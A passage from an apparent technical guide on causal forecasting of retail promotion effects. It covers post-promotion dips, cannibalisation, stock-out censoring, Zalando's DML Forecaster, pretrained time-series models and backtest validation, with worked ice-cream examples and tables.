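| Cereal | 41.6 | 103.2 | 37.5 | 61.6 | 57.5 | 53.4 |
| Frozen pizza | 18.3 | 60.5 | 14.0 | 42.2 | 37.9 | 33.6 |
| Oral hygiene | 12.9 | 30.5 | 8.1 | 17.6 | 12.8 | 8.0 |
| Snacks | 29.8 | 62.6 | 22.4 | 32.8 | 25.4 | 18.0 |

A two-week dip would cancel more than half of the uplift for oral hygiene products, perhaps because people don't brush more often when toothpaste is discounted. The dips in the table are probably too deep, because Hewage and colleagues counted a week after a promotion as "post-promotional" only if its sales fell below the estimated baseline. Even if promotions had no after-effect and sales varied by chance around 100 tubs with a standard deviation of 20, the weeks below 100 would average 84.

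The same labels affect their comparison of forecasting methods, which they trained on the first 130 weeks and tested on the last 26. The errors below are relative to ordinary week-to-week changes in sales, and lower is better. Actual sales in the post-promotion weeks of the test averaged 24% below the baseline.

| Method | Error, normal weeks | Error, promoted weeks | Error, post-promotion weeks | Forecast for post-promotion weeks, relative to baseline |
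|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing | 1.15 | 1.41 | 0.84 | +37% |
| Base-lift | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.26 | −26% |
| LightGBM without labels | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.41 | −1% |
| LightGBM with labels | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.28 | −23% |

Exponential smoothing treats a promotion's peak as a rise in normal sales, so its forecast is highest right after the promotion, when sales are lowest. Base-lift, a common method among retailers, estimates the baseline from unpromoted weeks, then adds the average uplift in promoted weeks and subtracts the average dip afterwards. LightGBM predicted almost no dip until Hewage and colleagues gave it labels for these weeks, even though its inputs included sales in each of the previous three weeks.

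A retailer can't know these labels in advance, because they depend on the sales it is trying to forecast. The errors of base-lift and labelled LightGBM in post-promotion weeks are therefore lower than a retailer would get in practice. The number of weeks since the last promotion is a safer input, because a forecaster can get it from the promotion calendar.

In store data, forecasters often see no dip at all, although records of household purchases show that shoppers buy earlier, and buy more, during promotions. van Heerde, Leeflang and Wittink (1999), in *The estimation of pre- and postpromotion dips with store-level scanner data*, go through possible reasons. Households use up their stocks at different speeds, which spreads the dip thinly over several weeks. A display that stays up for a few days after the promotion also adds sales that mask it. They therefore let a discount affect sales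 for up to six weeks on either side. For one brand and one type of promotion, the model is

log q_t = a + α log r_t + Σ_u β_u log r_(t−u) + Σ_v γ_v log r_(t+v) + store and week effects

Here r is the price divided by the regular price, u counts weeks back and v counts weeks ahead. A positive β₁ means a low price last week reduces sales this week. A positive γ₁ means shoppers wait for next week's discount.

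In a year of data on three tuna and six toilet-paper brands, they found such effects for eight of the nine. The dips totaled between 4% and 25% of the promotion's effect in its own week, which would be 1 to 8 of the 30 tubs. For tuna, the effects before a promotion tended to last longer than those after it. This complicates the placebo test because shoppers waiting for the promotion lower the test's result while hidden demand raises it. The two can cancel, so the test can pass even when the uplift estimate is wrong.

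Chains also space out their promotions. Lan, Lloyd and colleagues, in *Are Food Price Promotions Predictable?*, followed 500 food products for 137 weeks in the seven largest British supermarket chains. For a wide range of them, a discount became more likely the longer the product had gone without one. Earlier studies had found the same for ketchup in the United States and the opposite for orange juice. Both patterns require an arrow from past promotions to this week's promotion, which makes past promotions a confounder.

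If the chain in the ice-cream example promotes every fourth week, the three weeks in between sell 92, 96 and 97 tubs, an average of 95. Comparing promoted with unpromoted weeks then gives an uplift of 35, which is higher than the gross uplift of 30 and more than double the net uplift of 15. The dip lowers the baseline, so it increases the estimated gain instead of reducing it. To correct this, the forecaster can adjust for recent promotions and then add up the promotion's effects over all the weeks it affects. With several promotions, the forecaster needs to add up the effects of the whole plan, because each promotion can fall in another's dip.

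### Sales taken from other products

A promotion on chocolate ice cream usually takes some sales from vanilla. Aguilar-Palacios, Munoz-Romero and Rojo-Alvarez (2021), in *Causal Quantification of Cannibalization During Promotional Sales in Grocery Retail*, call this cannibalisation and warn that it can lead to wasted food and lost profits. For example, a store that promotes one brand of fresh pasta but orders the usual amount of another may have to throw some of the second brand away. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Promotional Sales Forecasting* (2021), a doctoral thesis supervised by two of the three, also treats cannibalisation as a causal question. It cites a British regulator's finding that supermarket promotions typically raise a product's sales by 200%. If a promotion sells 200 extra units, and a third of those sales are taken from a similar product that normally sells 100, the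 similar product loses two thirds of its sales.

Researchers long thought the share was much higher than a third. Studies of household purchases attributed about 74% of the response to a promotion to brand switching, and many readers concluded that when a brand gains 100 units, its rivals lose 74. van Heerde, Gupta and Wittink (2003), in *Is 3/4 of the Sales Promotion Bump Due to Brand Switching?*, show with a coffee example why this is wrong:

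- On 1,000 shopping trips, households buy 200 packs of coffee, 36 of them Folgers and 164 of other brands.
- A promotion raises Folgers' share of coffee purchases from 18% to 21.8%, and Folgers sells 9.2 more packs.
- If households still bought 200 packs in total, the other brands would sell 156.4, a loss of 7.6 packs, or more than 80% of Folgers' gain.
- But the promotion also raises the total to about 207 packs, so the other brands sell 161.8. They lose only 2.2 packs, or 24% of the gain.

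Across the product categories in earlier studies, the same correction reduces the rivals' loss from 74 units to about 33 for every 100 that the promoted brand gains. However, the calculation assumes that shoppers spread the seven extra packs over all brands in proportion to their shares, which is odd because a Folgers promotion prompted those purchases.

A later study, *Decomposing the sales promotion bump with store data* (van Heerde, Leeflang and Wittink, 2004), fitted regressions to store sales in four datasets instead of starting from household choices. On average, about a third of the extra sales came from other brands, a third from other weeks and a third from category growth. Discounts advertised in a flyer were mainly associated with sales from other weeks, and discounts with only a display were mainly associated with category growth. Deeper discounts also tended to bring more category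 growth.

A manufacturer gains from brand switching, but a retailer that earns the same margin on both brands does not. On the 2004 figures, about 10 of the 30 extra tubs would be new business for the retailer. Some of those 10 may come from rival stores, which is still a gain for the chain.

Studies differ widely on where a promotion's extra sales come from. *Decomposing the sales promotion bump accounting for cross-category effects* (Leeflang, Parreño Selva and colleagues, 2008) used daily sales of individual items and found that, out of 100 extra units, 6 came from stockpiling, 22 from other items in the category and 72 from category growth. Other categories lost 11 units to the promoted item but gained 20 because shoppers bought complements, such as wafer cones with ice cream. The store's net gain was therefore 72 − 11 + 20 = 81 units, though few of the effects on other categories were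 statistically significant.

Store size may explain some of the variation. *Estimating cannibalizing effects of sales promotions* covers three years of pound-cake sales with price cuts of 10% and 15%. Cannibalisation was substantial only in large supermarkets and absent in small ones, possibly because small stores stock fewer competing cakes.

### Why substitutes make poor controls

The graph needs an arrow from each product's promotion to the sales of its substitutes and complements. It also needs the chain's promotion calendar as a common cause of all the promotions, because a buyer may avoid discounting chocolate and vanilla in the same week.

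Because of these arrows, vanilla is not a valid control for a chocolate promotion, even though both have the same seasons, weather and festivals. Suppose the promotion raises chocolate sales from 100 to 130 tubs and lowers vanilla sales from 100 to 90 because shoppers switch. Difference-in-differences gives an effect of 30 − (−10) = 40 tubs, but the true effect on chocolate is 30, and the chain's gain is 20. Using wafer cones as the control would instead make the estimate too low. If the promotion adds 6 packs of cones, the estimate is 30 − 6 = 24.

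A regression with a separate week effect for each category makes the same comparison, because it estimates the week effect partly from the substitutes. The error is small in a category with many products. If chocolate takes its 10 tubs evenly from nine other flavours, each loses about one, and the estimate is 31.

The forecaster should adjust for vanilla's price and promotion but not for vanilla's sales in the same week. The buyer sets vanilla's price, which affects chocolate sales, whereas vanilla's sales are partly a result of the chocolate promotion. If the buyer tends to promote vanilla when chocolate is at full price, leaving out vanilla's price makes the estimate of chocolate's baseline sales too low.

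A category with ten brands can produce more than a hundred such variables. In *Forecasting own brand sales*, Li, Fok and Franses (2019) forecast sales of 169 brands one week ahead, using rivals' past sales and rivals' prices and promotions for the coming week. For most brands, Lasso, a regression that sets the coefficients of unhelpful inputs to zero, was more accurate than a model using only the brand's own data. But when several rivals' prices move together, Lasso keeps one almost at random, so the brands it selects may not be the true substitutes.

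Another remedy is to treat close substitutes as one group and take controls from outside it. Menchetti and Bojinov (2020), in *Estimating the effectiveness of permanent price reductions for competing products*, did this for the Italian chain that cut its cookie prices in October 2018. They paired ten store-brand cookies with the most similar rival brands, forecast the sales of each pair jointly, and took controls from categories such as wine. They assumed that a price cut did not affect cookies outside its pair. They found a minor, short-lived gain for the store brands and no significant effect on the rivals. An analysis that ignored effects within pairs wrongly found that the cut had raised sales.

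This result conflicts with Menchetti's C-ARIMA estimates for the same price cut, which showed sizeable gains over six months. The use of wine as a control may explain part of the difference. The chain cut the prices of 707 store-brand products at once, hoping to attract new customers. If it succeeded, those customers probably bought wine too, so comparing against wine would remove part of the gain. The C-ARIMA forecast also omits temporary promotions, and that would widen the gap.

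### Finding the related products

Forecasters can guess that vanilla competes with chocolate, but a supermarket has thousands of less obvious pairs. Gaur, Kaynar and Zhu, in *Causal Product Networks*, searched for them by running the PC algorithm on records of what American households bought together. The data covered 250 products in 25 categories, with 4,907 to 14,472 shopping baskets for most groups of products. Because most baskets contain few of the products, they ran the algorithm on many small samples and kept the links that stood out. For pasta and related foods, the resulting network had 56 parameters, compared with 2,750 when every product is linked to every other, and it fit the baskets better.

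Some links appeared only between individual products: purchases of drinks and condiments were independent at the category level, but buying fruit juice seemed to lead to buying salad dressing. Gaur and colleagues do not claim that such links are causal and recommend testing them in field experiments. The two products may also sell together because a family buys both for a barbecue or a chain promotes both in the same week. A retailer could use the network to choose which products to watch during its next randomised promotion.

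Online merchants' promotions can cannibalise one another's sales. *Multiple Treatments Causal Effects Estimation with Task Embeddings and Balanced Representation Learning* (2025) estimates that when competing merchants run promotions at the same time, the combined effect is smaller than the sum of the separate effects. *CanniUplift* (2026) estimates what share of each customer's extra spending from a coupon comes at the expense of other sellers. The estimated share was higher for customers who had recently visited many sellers of the same kind of product, and for those who had been looking at more expensive items. A coupon can reduce total spending by customers in the latter group by steering them to something cheaper. These patterns are plausible, but they are evidence only for the direction of the estimates, because nobody can observe an individual customer's true share.

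### Sales hidden by an empty shelf

Recorded sales are the smaller of demand and stock:

sales = min(demand, stock)

The graph therefore needs separate variables for demand and recorded sales in place of a single "sales" variable. Promotion, season, location and the festival affect demand, which nobody records directly. Demand and stock determine recorded sales. Promotion also has an arrow to stock, because stores order more when they know a promotion is coming.

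In the earlier example of ten promoted ordinary weeks, the store sold all 150 of its tubs in five of the weeks, and dropping those weeks cut the estimated uplift from 30 to 10. Even 30 is too low if shoppers wanted more tubs than the store had. If they wanted 170 in each of those five weeks, average demand over the ten weeks was 140 and the uplift was 40. Dropping the weeks when the freezer emptied is harmless only if the store ran out for a reason unrelated to demand, such as a broken delivery van.

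Censored regression keeps these weeks but uses only what is certain about them, which is that demand was at least 150. If f is the probability density of demand and F its cumulative distribution, each week contributes one of two terms to the likelihood:

- stock left over: f(sales)
- sold out: 1 − F(sales)

The forecaster then estimates average demand with and without a promotion by finding the values that make the sales records from all the weeks most probable. These estimates depend on the assumed shape of the demand distribution, because the records don't show how far demand rose above 150.

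Hourly data, such as the Dingdong records with stock-outs marked, reduce this dependence. If the freezer emptied on Friday evening after selling 150 tubs, and stores with enough stock sell 75% of a promoted week's tubs by then, demand for the week was about 150 ÷ 0.75 = 200 tubs. The 75% must come from promoted weeks because shoppers may come earlier when there is a discount. Stock records can also be wrong, for example when the computer shows five tubs in an empty freezer. *Inventory record inaccuracy in grocery retailing* (2025) examines the role of promotions and perishability in such errors.

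Stock-outs can hide cannibalisation as well. Vanilla may lose 10 tubs to the chocolate promotion and regain 6 once the chocolate runs out, so its sales for the week fall by only 4. One stock-out can also lead to another, because a store that sells all 150 tubs it stocked and then forecasts sales of 150 will order too few next time.

### Amazon's hidden demand

Demand can also be hidden while there is plenty of stock. To shorten delivery times, Amazon began to suppress distant products in its search results, and their recorded sales fell. The company wanted to know how much customers would have bought if the products had stayed visible, so that it could advise local sellers what to stock. Basu, Kumar and Kaveri (2025), in *GCF*, report that an ordinary forecasting model trained on the reduced sales had a 58% higher error. Their alternative, Graph Causal Forecasting, works in four steps:

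1. Forecast demand from nearby customers, which the change in search results should not affect, using the past eight quarters.
2. Link products that customers viewed in the same session. This "graph" is a network of related products, not a causal graph.
3. Use a neural network to estimate the hidden demand from distant customers, based on local demand for the linked products and how it has changed over time.
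4. Add the two forecasts and recommend the products with a total above a threshold.

On Amazon's data, the method's error was 75.3% lower than that of a baseline that averaged demand for linked local products. Difference-in-differences, with controls from the same category, reduced the error by almost as much, 74.4%. The new method's main advantage was in identifying high-demand products. Its precision, the share of its picks that were right, was 10.3% above the baseline's, while the precision of difference-in-differences was 19.4% below it. After Amazon deployed the method in 2023, the number of products that customers viewed rose by 1,399 basis points (hundredths of a per cent) and the number that sold rose by 310.

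Basu and colleagues also tested the method on public traffic data from Los Angeles. They hid the night-time speeds after the first two months and estimated them from daytime speeds. The method's mean squared error was 25% lower than CausalImpact's and 15% lower than that of a neural network designed for counterfactual forecasts.

The linked products may have the same flaw as vanilla. Customers who view two products in one session are often choosing between them, so when the distant one drops out of the search results, some buy the local one instead. This raises local sales, so an estimate based on them overstates the hidden demand. The traffic test can't reveal this error, because cars don't move to the daytime when a sensor stops recording at night.

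A grocer could adapt the idea by using stores that kept enough ice cream as controls for stores that ran out. Amazon suppressed products because of distance, but a grocer's freezers tend to empty where demand is highest, so the stores that ran out probably had more demand than their controls. Comparing stores with similar sales up to the hour when the freezer emptied would remove part of that difference.

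## Putting the effect into the forecast

The ice-cream planner knows that a promotion adds 30 tubs and has to decide how many to order. The usual forecast may already include some promotions, in which case adding 30 to it gives too high a number. In the 100 store-weeks, ordinary weeks averaged 106 tubs because ten of those fifty weeks had a promotion. Adding 30 gives 136, but stores sold 130 in promoted ordinary weeks.

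One way to avoid counting promotions twice is to forecast the baseline of 100 from unpromoted weeks and add 30 if a promotion is planned. The other is to start from the 106, which already includes the average effect of promotions, and adjust it for whether a promotion is planned. The chain promotes in 20% of ordinary weeks, so the forecast is 106 + 30 × (1 − 0.2) = 130 with a promotion and 106 + 30 × (0 − 0.2) = 100 without one. The second method suits fashion retailers, whose products are discounted so often that few full-price weeks remain to estimate a baseline from.

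### Zalando's three-part forecaster

Schultz, Stephan and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Forecasting for Pricing*, apply the second method to clothes at Zalando. Their DML Forecaster consists of three transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models:

- The demand model forecasts an article's weekly demand, q₀, from past demand, catalogue details and other information, but does not see the future discount.
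- The discount model forecasts the discount, d₀, that the article would usually get in that week.
- The elasticity model estimates e, the article's price elasticity. Its last step allows only negative values.

For a planned discount d, the forecast is

q = q₀ × ((1 − d) / (1 − d₀))^e

With a constant elasticity e, as in the log-log regression, changing the price from p₀ to p multiplies demand by (p / p₀)^e. Each price is the recommended price times (1 − discount), so the recommended price cancels out of the ratio.

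Suppose the demand model forecasts 200 units and the expected discount is 10%. The table gives the forecast for several plans, using the true elasticity of −2 and a confounded estimate of −3.

| Planned discount | Forecast with elasticity −2 | Forecast with elasticity −3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 162 | 146 |
| 10% | 200 | 200 |
| 20% | 253 | 285 |
| 30% | 331 | 425 |
| 50% | 648 | 1,166 |

A wrong elasticity adds no error to the forecast at the expected discount, but the error grows as the planned discount moves away from the expected one. A retailer that stocks 425 units for the 30% discount will have about 94 left over.

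The expected discount belongs in the formula because the demand model learned from weeks in which Zalando was discounting as usual, so its 200 units already include the effect of a typical discount. Without d₀, the forecast for a 30% discount would be 200 ÷ 0.7² = 408 units instead of 331. The discount model also helps in training. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log q − log q₀ = e × (log(1 − d) − log(1 − d₀))

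so the elasticity links leftover demand to leftover price, as in double machine learning. In simulated data, removing the discount model more than tripled the error in the estimated price effect.

Both forecasts have to use the same information. Suppose the demand model's inputs identify a week as Cyber Week, when Zalando usually discounts by 40%, but the discount model's inputs do not, so it predicts a 10% discount. The demand forecast then already includes the effect of a 40% discount. If the planned discount is also 40% and the elasticity is −2, the formula multiplies that forecast by another (0.9 ÷ 0.6)² = 2.25.

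Using an average discount also causes an error when past discounts varied widely. Suppose an article sells 100 units a week at full price and 400 at half price, and each price applied in half of similar weeks. Average demand is 250 and the average discount is 25%, so the formula gives 250 × 0.75² ≈ 141 units at full price instead of 100. If the discounts had been 0% and 20%, the formula would give 104.

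### Departures from standard double machine learning

Schultz and colleagues want good forecasts at different discounts more than an unbiased effect, and they change the standard method in several ways:

- They do not assume that the data include every confounder. A hidden reason for discounting an article can therefore still distort e.
- They fit one elasticity model to all the articles. The standard method estimates the effect separately in each half of the data and averages the results.
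- They train the demand and discount models on half of the articles each, keeping all sizes of an article together. When forecasting, they combine predictions from models that saw an article in training with predictions from models that did not, using the geometric mean. Cross-fitting uses only the second kind.
- They chose a multiplicative formula because it matches their understanding of demand. The mathematical guarantees for double machine learning apply to a regression on the leftovers and do not automatically carry over.

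Forcing e to be negative also hides evidence of confounding, because an estimate that would have been positive comes out close to zero.

### One model, multipliers or three parts

The simplest design is one forecasting model with the planned price as an input. Zalando's earlier system, which Kunz and colleagues describe, is a refined version. The planned discount goes straight to the network's last layer, where predicted demand rises with the discount along a curve made of straight segments. This curve can take more shapes than a constant elasticity allows. But the system doesn't model how Zalando sets discounts, so when discounts follow demand, the curve partly reflects that demand as well as the effect of the discount.

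A second design multiplies a baseline by a separately estimated effect. For comparison, Schultz and colleagues use a basic version that multiplies last week's sales by the ratio of the new price to the old price, raised to the elasticity. This is easy to check in a spreadsheet, but it carries over whatever was unusual about last week. For example, if a cold spell had cut last week's sales from 250 units to 200 and the discount then rose from 10% to 30%, the forecast would be 331 units instead of 413.

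The separate effect can come from any source, including an experiment, while a single model with price as an input has no obvious place to insert an experimental result. With the elasticity of −0.34 that Bray and colleagues measured using random prices, the 30% plan in the table would sell about 218 units. That figure leaves out the effect of the signs and displays that usually accompany a promotion, but the gap between it and the figures of 331 and 425 shows how much the choice of elasticity matters.

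*Testing World Models on Actions They Have Never Seen* (Iyer, 2026) compared two ways of predicting how a new plan would change sales in simulated stores. A single neural network was typically off by a factor of about 2.9. A split design, which used the network only for weeks with nothing planned and a simple regression for the effect of the plan, was off by a factor of about 1.2. However, sales in those stores followed the curve that the regression assumed. When the gain from deeper discounts levelled off instead, the split design was off by a factor of 2, compared with 4 for the network alone.

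The three-part design is worth the extra work when discounts change often and the data include most of the reasons for the changes. If a rule sets the discount and the discount model predicts it almost perfectly, there is hardly any leftover discount to learn from, so an experiment and a multiplier are the better choice.

Planners who set budgets often need a forecast for a whole category. Ali and Gürlek (2020), in *Automatic Interpretable Retail forecasting with promotional scenarios*, developed FAIR, which forecasts each category in each store several periods ahead under different marketing plans. It combines base sales that adapt over time, seasonality for each category and store, and the effects of marketing in the same and other categories. It also corrects for the kind of error that ridge regression's penalty caused in the 100 store-weeks. In data on 30 categories from three chains,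 this error made forecasts less accurate, and FAIR was more accurate than boosted trees.

A category forecast also removes the need to work out which sales chocolate took from vanilla, since switching within the category cancels out. But stores still need a forecast for each flavour to place orders.

### Pretrained models that accept a price plan

A pretrained time-series model learns from a large collection of series and can then forecast a new one without further training. *Chronos-2* (2025) presents such a model, which also accepts planned future inputs. The model forecast a Rossmann drugstore's weekly sales for the next quarter much more accurately when it had the store's promotion and holiday calendar as well as its past sales. A later guide, also titled *Chronos-2* (2026), explains that users supply future inputs as a table, which could include planned prices. The model does not accept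 fixed attributes such as store size, and its accuracy drops when a series has fewer than about ten observations.

To use a plan, TimesFM 2.5, another pretrained model, fits a linear model of sales on the plan for groups of 2,048 series, then forecasts what the linear model leaves unexplained. Iyer and Dabbeeru (2026) tested it on nine retail datasets in *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain*, and adding the plan reduced its error on eight. On all nine, it was less accurate than the average of LightGBM and a neural network that they had tuned on the retailers' own data.

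Entering a planned price does not turn these conditional forecasts into interventional ones. *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions* (2026) tested pretrained models on two physical systems whose controls experimenters had set at random, and the models underestimated the effects of those controls by a factor of two to five. A retail forecast with the same fault would add 26 to 65 units for the 30% discount in the table instead of 131.

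The weak response came partly from the models, not just the data. In simulations where the data were enough to identify the effect, ordinary least squares recovered all of the difference between two systems, Chronos-2 recovered 75%, and TiRex-2 recovered 34%. Extra training on 3,000 synthetic series with interventions reduced the gap by 52–61% and raised ordinary forecasting error by only 1–3%.

*Interventional Time Series Priors for Causal Foundation Models* (2026) describes how to make such training data. A program draws a random causal model and generates series from it, then generates them again with one variable deliberately set, for example held at a fixed value or raised in steps. The pretrained model learns to predict the outcome in the second run from the first series and the planned values. This training may teach a model the general pattern that promotions follow demand, but it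 can't reveal a local festival that nobody recorded. A more cautious option is to use the pretrained model only for the forecast q₀, without the plan, and add the other two parts separately.

### Plans that run over several weeks

The DML Forecaster's formula adjusts each week's demand for that week's discount alone. A deep discount in week 1 therefore does nothing to the forecast for week 2, even if shoppers have filled their freezers. The package by Goldman and Quistorff can add delayed effects, by relating unexpected promotions in one week to unexpected sales in the next. This works if the chain fixed both weeks in advance. If buyers choose week 2's promotion after seeing week 1's sales, the forecaster needs the g-formula, which a computer can apply by simulation:

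1. Fit a model of week 1 sales, given the promotion and its adjustment set. Fit another of week 2 sales, given both promotions, week 1 sales and the adjustment set for the second promotion.
2. Set week 1's promotion to the plan and draw a sales figure from the first model, including its random variation.
3. Set week 2's promotion. If the plan is a rule, such as "promote again if week 1 is weak", apply the rule to the sales figure from step 2.
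4. Draw week 2 sales from the second model, using the simulated week 1 sales.
5. Repeat a few thousand times and average each week's sales.
6. Do the same for every other plan, and compare the averages.

In the earlier two-week example, 80% of promoted stores and 30% of unpromoted ones had strong sales in week 1, and without a second promotion they then sold 80 tubs after a strong week and 100 after a weak one. Suppose strong first weeks average 142 tubs and weak ones 82, which gives the familiar averages of 130 with a promotion and 100 without. If a promotion in week 2 adds 30 tubs either way, the simulation gives these averages:

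| Plan | Week 1 | Week 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No promotion | 100 | 94 | 194 |
| Week 1 only | 130 | 84 | 214 |
| Week 2 only | 100 | 124 | 224 |
| Both weeks | 130 | 114 | 244 |
| Week 1, and week 2 only if week 1 is weak | 130 | 90 | 220 |

Two promotions together add 50 tubs, not 60. The plan with a promotion only in week 2 looks better than the plan with one only in week 1, partly because the table stops before week 3, when the dip from its promotion would appear. The simulation should therefore run until the last promotion's effects have faded.

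Random draws matter because week 2 sales depend on what each store sold in week 1, not on the average. If the second model used the average of 130 as its input, it would treat every store as having had a strong week and forecast 80 tubs instead of 84. Hidden demand can partly explain the link between the two weeks' sales without biasing the simulation, as long as buyers respond only to recorded information. But if a planner can sense that demand, as with the festival, the simulation is biased too.

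Some forecasting models would get the dip after a promotion wrong. Iyer and Dabbeeru added a one-week promotion with a 20% price cut to their neural network's inputs. The network's forecast for the following week went up on six of eight datasets, by as much as 54%. This may be because past promotions often ran for several weeks or coincided with strong demand.

Errors also build up when a model uses its own forecasts as inputs. In a year-long test, the same network forecast 13 weeks at a time and treated each forecast as actual sales for the next block. On all seven datasets, it was less accurate this way than when it forecast all 52 weeks at once. LightGBM also lost accuracy this way on four of them. For a long plan, a forecaster should compare the simulation with a direct forecast of the same period.

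### Discounts nobody has tried

A planner may want to test a 60% discount when the product's deepest so far was 40%. *CovNovBench* (2026), a benchmark for such cases, calls this covariate novelty, meaning that the plan contains a value missing from the product's history. The data then give no direct evidence of the 60% discount's effect, so the forecast depends on the shape the model assumes for the curve relating discount to sales.

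A model with a constant elasticity puts no upper limit on predicted sales. In the example with 200 units, it would predict sales of 16,200 units at a 90% discount. Tree models make the opposite error, because they treat any discount beyond the deepest in the data like the deepest one. In Iyer's simulated stores, where past cuts ran from 10% to 40%, LightGBM predicted only a tenth of the true gain from a 60% cut. In stores where the gain from deeper cuts levelled off, a regression with a constant elasticity predicted nearly 17 times the true gain.

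Iyer then restricted the effect of price to a curve with a few built-in rules. A plan multiplies sales by m, where

log m = a₁(1 − exp(−c/b)) − a₂ log(1 − c) − γ log(r / p̄)

Here c is the temporary cut, r is the current regular price, and p̄ is the product's usual price. The other letters are positive numbers that the model learns. The first term levels off as the cut deepens, and the second keeps growing, as it would with a constant elasticity, so fitting the model to the data sets how much each contributes. The third gives a lasting change in the regular price its own elasticity. Without a record of the regular price, the neural network did not separate lasting changes from temporary cuts and predicted 6.4 times the true gain from a 10% lower regular price.

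In the stores where gains levelled off, the rules cut the network's typical error from a factor of 4 to a factor of 1.3. A simple regression with the same rules did slightly better, at 1.2. When the true curve had a kink that the rules could not reproduce, the network with the rules beat that regression in 36 of 40 simulated worlds.

The results on real sales were less clear. Iyer removed every discount above 30% from the training data for 55 breakfast products in 77 stores, then forecast the weeks with deeper discounts but no display or advertisement. The rules reduced the network's error from 63% to 56% of sales, but LightGBM's error was 53% without them. The regression with the rules had an error of 126%, so a formula that works within the usual range can fail badly just beyond it. It is safer to test the 60% discount in a few randomly chosen stores before forecasting it for the chain.

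### How uncertain the forecast is

The DML Forecaster gives a single number for each week, and Schultz and colleagues leave ranges to future work. A forecaster can build one from the errors in the two components. If these errors are independent, then on the log scale

variance of log q = σ² + (log((1 − d) / (1 − d₀)))² × se²

where σ is the usual error of the demand forecast as a share of sales, including week-to-week variation, and se is the standard error of the elasticity. If σ is 0.20 and the elasticity is −2 with a standard error of 0.4, the forecast of 331 units has a 95% range of about 213 to 513. For a 50% discount, it is 354 to 1,187 around a forecast of 648, because the further a plan moves from the expected discount, the more the elasticity matters.

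A planner choosing between two discounts for the same week can use a narrower range, because most of the error in the demand forecast affects both options and cancels out. Bad weather, for example, would lower sales under either discount. In the example, a 30% discount would sell 1.65 times as much as a 10% discount, with a range of 1.36 to 2.01 that reflects only uncertainty in the elasticity. To set the order quantity, the planner needs the full range, which also includes the error in the demand forecast.

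Such ranges don't cover confounding, and neither do ranges based on a model's past errors, because those errors come from promotions that buyers chose. Kolassa adds that promotions change how much demand varies as well as its average, so σ should be estimated from promoted weeks if there are enough of them.

A forecaster can also use the uncertainty to decide whether to change the price. *ACT, WAIT, or EXPERIMENT* (2026) describes a system that estimates elasticities with double machine learning, pools them, attaches ranges and recommends acting or waiting. Its elasticities are for list prices, and shopkeepers pass on only part of a list-price change. If shoppers' elasticity is −2 and shopkeepers pass on half of a cut, the list-price elasticity is about −1. Using the shelf-price elasticity to forecast the effect of a list-price cut would overstate sales.

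The estimates also go out of date. *Causal Multi-Task Demand Learning* (2026), which learns how demand responds to price from many products at once, warns that the model may need refitting when the pricing policy changes. The same applies to Zalando's design, because q₀ and d₀ both describe the old policy. They can support a forecast for a single unusual week, but the forecaster has to retrain both models once unusual discounts become routine.

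### From products to store totals

A store manager planning staffing needs a forecast of total sales, and adding up the product forecasts keeps that total consistent with the orders. For this to work, the product forecasts must be averages. A model trained to minimise absolute error, as Zalando's was on real data, predicts the median. If a product sells nothing in six weeks out of ten and five units in each of the others, its median is 0 and its average is 2. The forecast total for a thousand such products would be 0 instead of 2,000, and multiplying it by a promotion effect would still give 0.

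Uplifts do not add up either. If chocolate and strawberry each gain 30 tubs in separate forecasts, some of those tubs replace sales of other flavours or of each other. On the Dominick's data, Iyer and Dabbeeru used recent weeks to estimate what share of the combined uplift was a net gain for the category, and scaled all its products' forecasts to match. If baseline sales in the category are 500 tubs and two thirds of the 60 extra tubs are a net gain, the total becomes 540 instead of 560, and the forecast for chocolate falls from 130 to about 125. Iyer and Dabbeeru caution that this share is not a causal estimate, because the chain chose when to promote.

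Ranges are harder to add up than averages because products' forecast errors are correlated. Suppose a store sells 100 products, each with a forecast of 10 units and a standard error of 5. If the errors are independent, the total of 1,000 has a standard error of 50. If each pair of errors has a correlation of only 0.1, the standard error is about 165. Weather causes such correlations. So does using one elasticity estimate for several products, because an estimate that is too steep makes every discounted product's forecast too high.

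Chronos-2 gives a separate range for each series and week, which does not show how the errors move together. Iyer and Dabbeeru set their ranges from past errors at each level. Their 80% ranges contained 79% of outcomes for single products in single stores, but only 65–68% for store totals. To get a range for a promoted week's total, the forecaster can simulate all the products together, using the same draw of the elasticity and the weather for every product in each run.

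## Testing a forecast meant for decisions

Forecasters usually choose between models with a backtest. They hold back the most recent months of sales, fit each model to the earlier records and keep the one with the smallest error on the held-back months. The promotions in those months followed the chain's usual pattern, so a backtest measures how well a model forecasts if that pattern continues. If the planner changes the pattern, the ranking of the models can reverse.

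### How the wrong effect wins a backtest

Suppose the chain never recorded the season of the 100 store-weeks. The promotion is then the only input, and the forecaster has two models:

- An ordinary regression forecasts 210 tubs with a promotion and 120 without, an uplift of 90.
- A causal model has the correct uplift of 30, perhaps from an experiment, and forecasts 180 and 150.

The forecaster tests both models on 100 new store-weeks in which the chain scheduled promotions the same way as before. In this simplified example, every store-week sells exactly the average for its season and promotion status. For promoted weeks, the regression's forecast is 20 tubs too low in the 40 high-season weeks and 80 too high in the ten ordinary ones. Its root mean squared error is √((40 × 20² + 10 × 80²) ÷ 50) = 40 tubs, and the error is the same for unpromoted weeks. The causal model is wrong by 50 tubs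 every time, so the regression has the smaller error even though its estimate of the uplift is three times too high.

Under this policy, the regression does well because a promotion is a sign of high season. The table gives both errors for the case where the chain changes its policy but still promotes half of all store-weeks.

| High-season weeks promoted | Ordinary weeks promoted | Regression's error | Causal model's error |
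|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (as before) | 20% | 40 | 50 |
| 65% | 35% | 50 | 50 |
| 50% (at random) | 50% | 58 | 50 |
| 20% | 80% | 72 | 50 |

Ebbes, Papies and van Heerde (2011), in *The sense and non-sense of holdout sample validation*, proved the general result. With one predictor, sales follow

sales = a + θd + u

- d is 1 with a promotion and 0 without.
- θ is the true uplift, 30 tubs.
- u is everything else that affects sales. Here it is the season, which adds 50 tubs in high season and subtracts 50 in ordinary weeks.
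- s² is the variance of u, 2,500.
- C is the covariance of d and u, which measures the confounding. Here it is 15.
- Q is the variance of d, 0.25.

The proof takes three steps. With plenty of data, the regression's slope settles at θ + C/Q, which is 30 + 60 = 90. Its forecast error in any week is therefore u − (C/Q)(d − average d). Squaring this and averaging over the holdout gives

s² + C²/Q − 2C·C_h/Q

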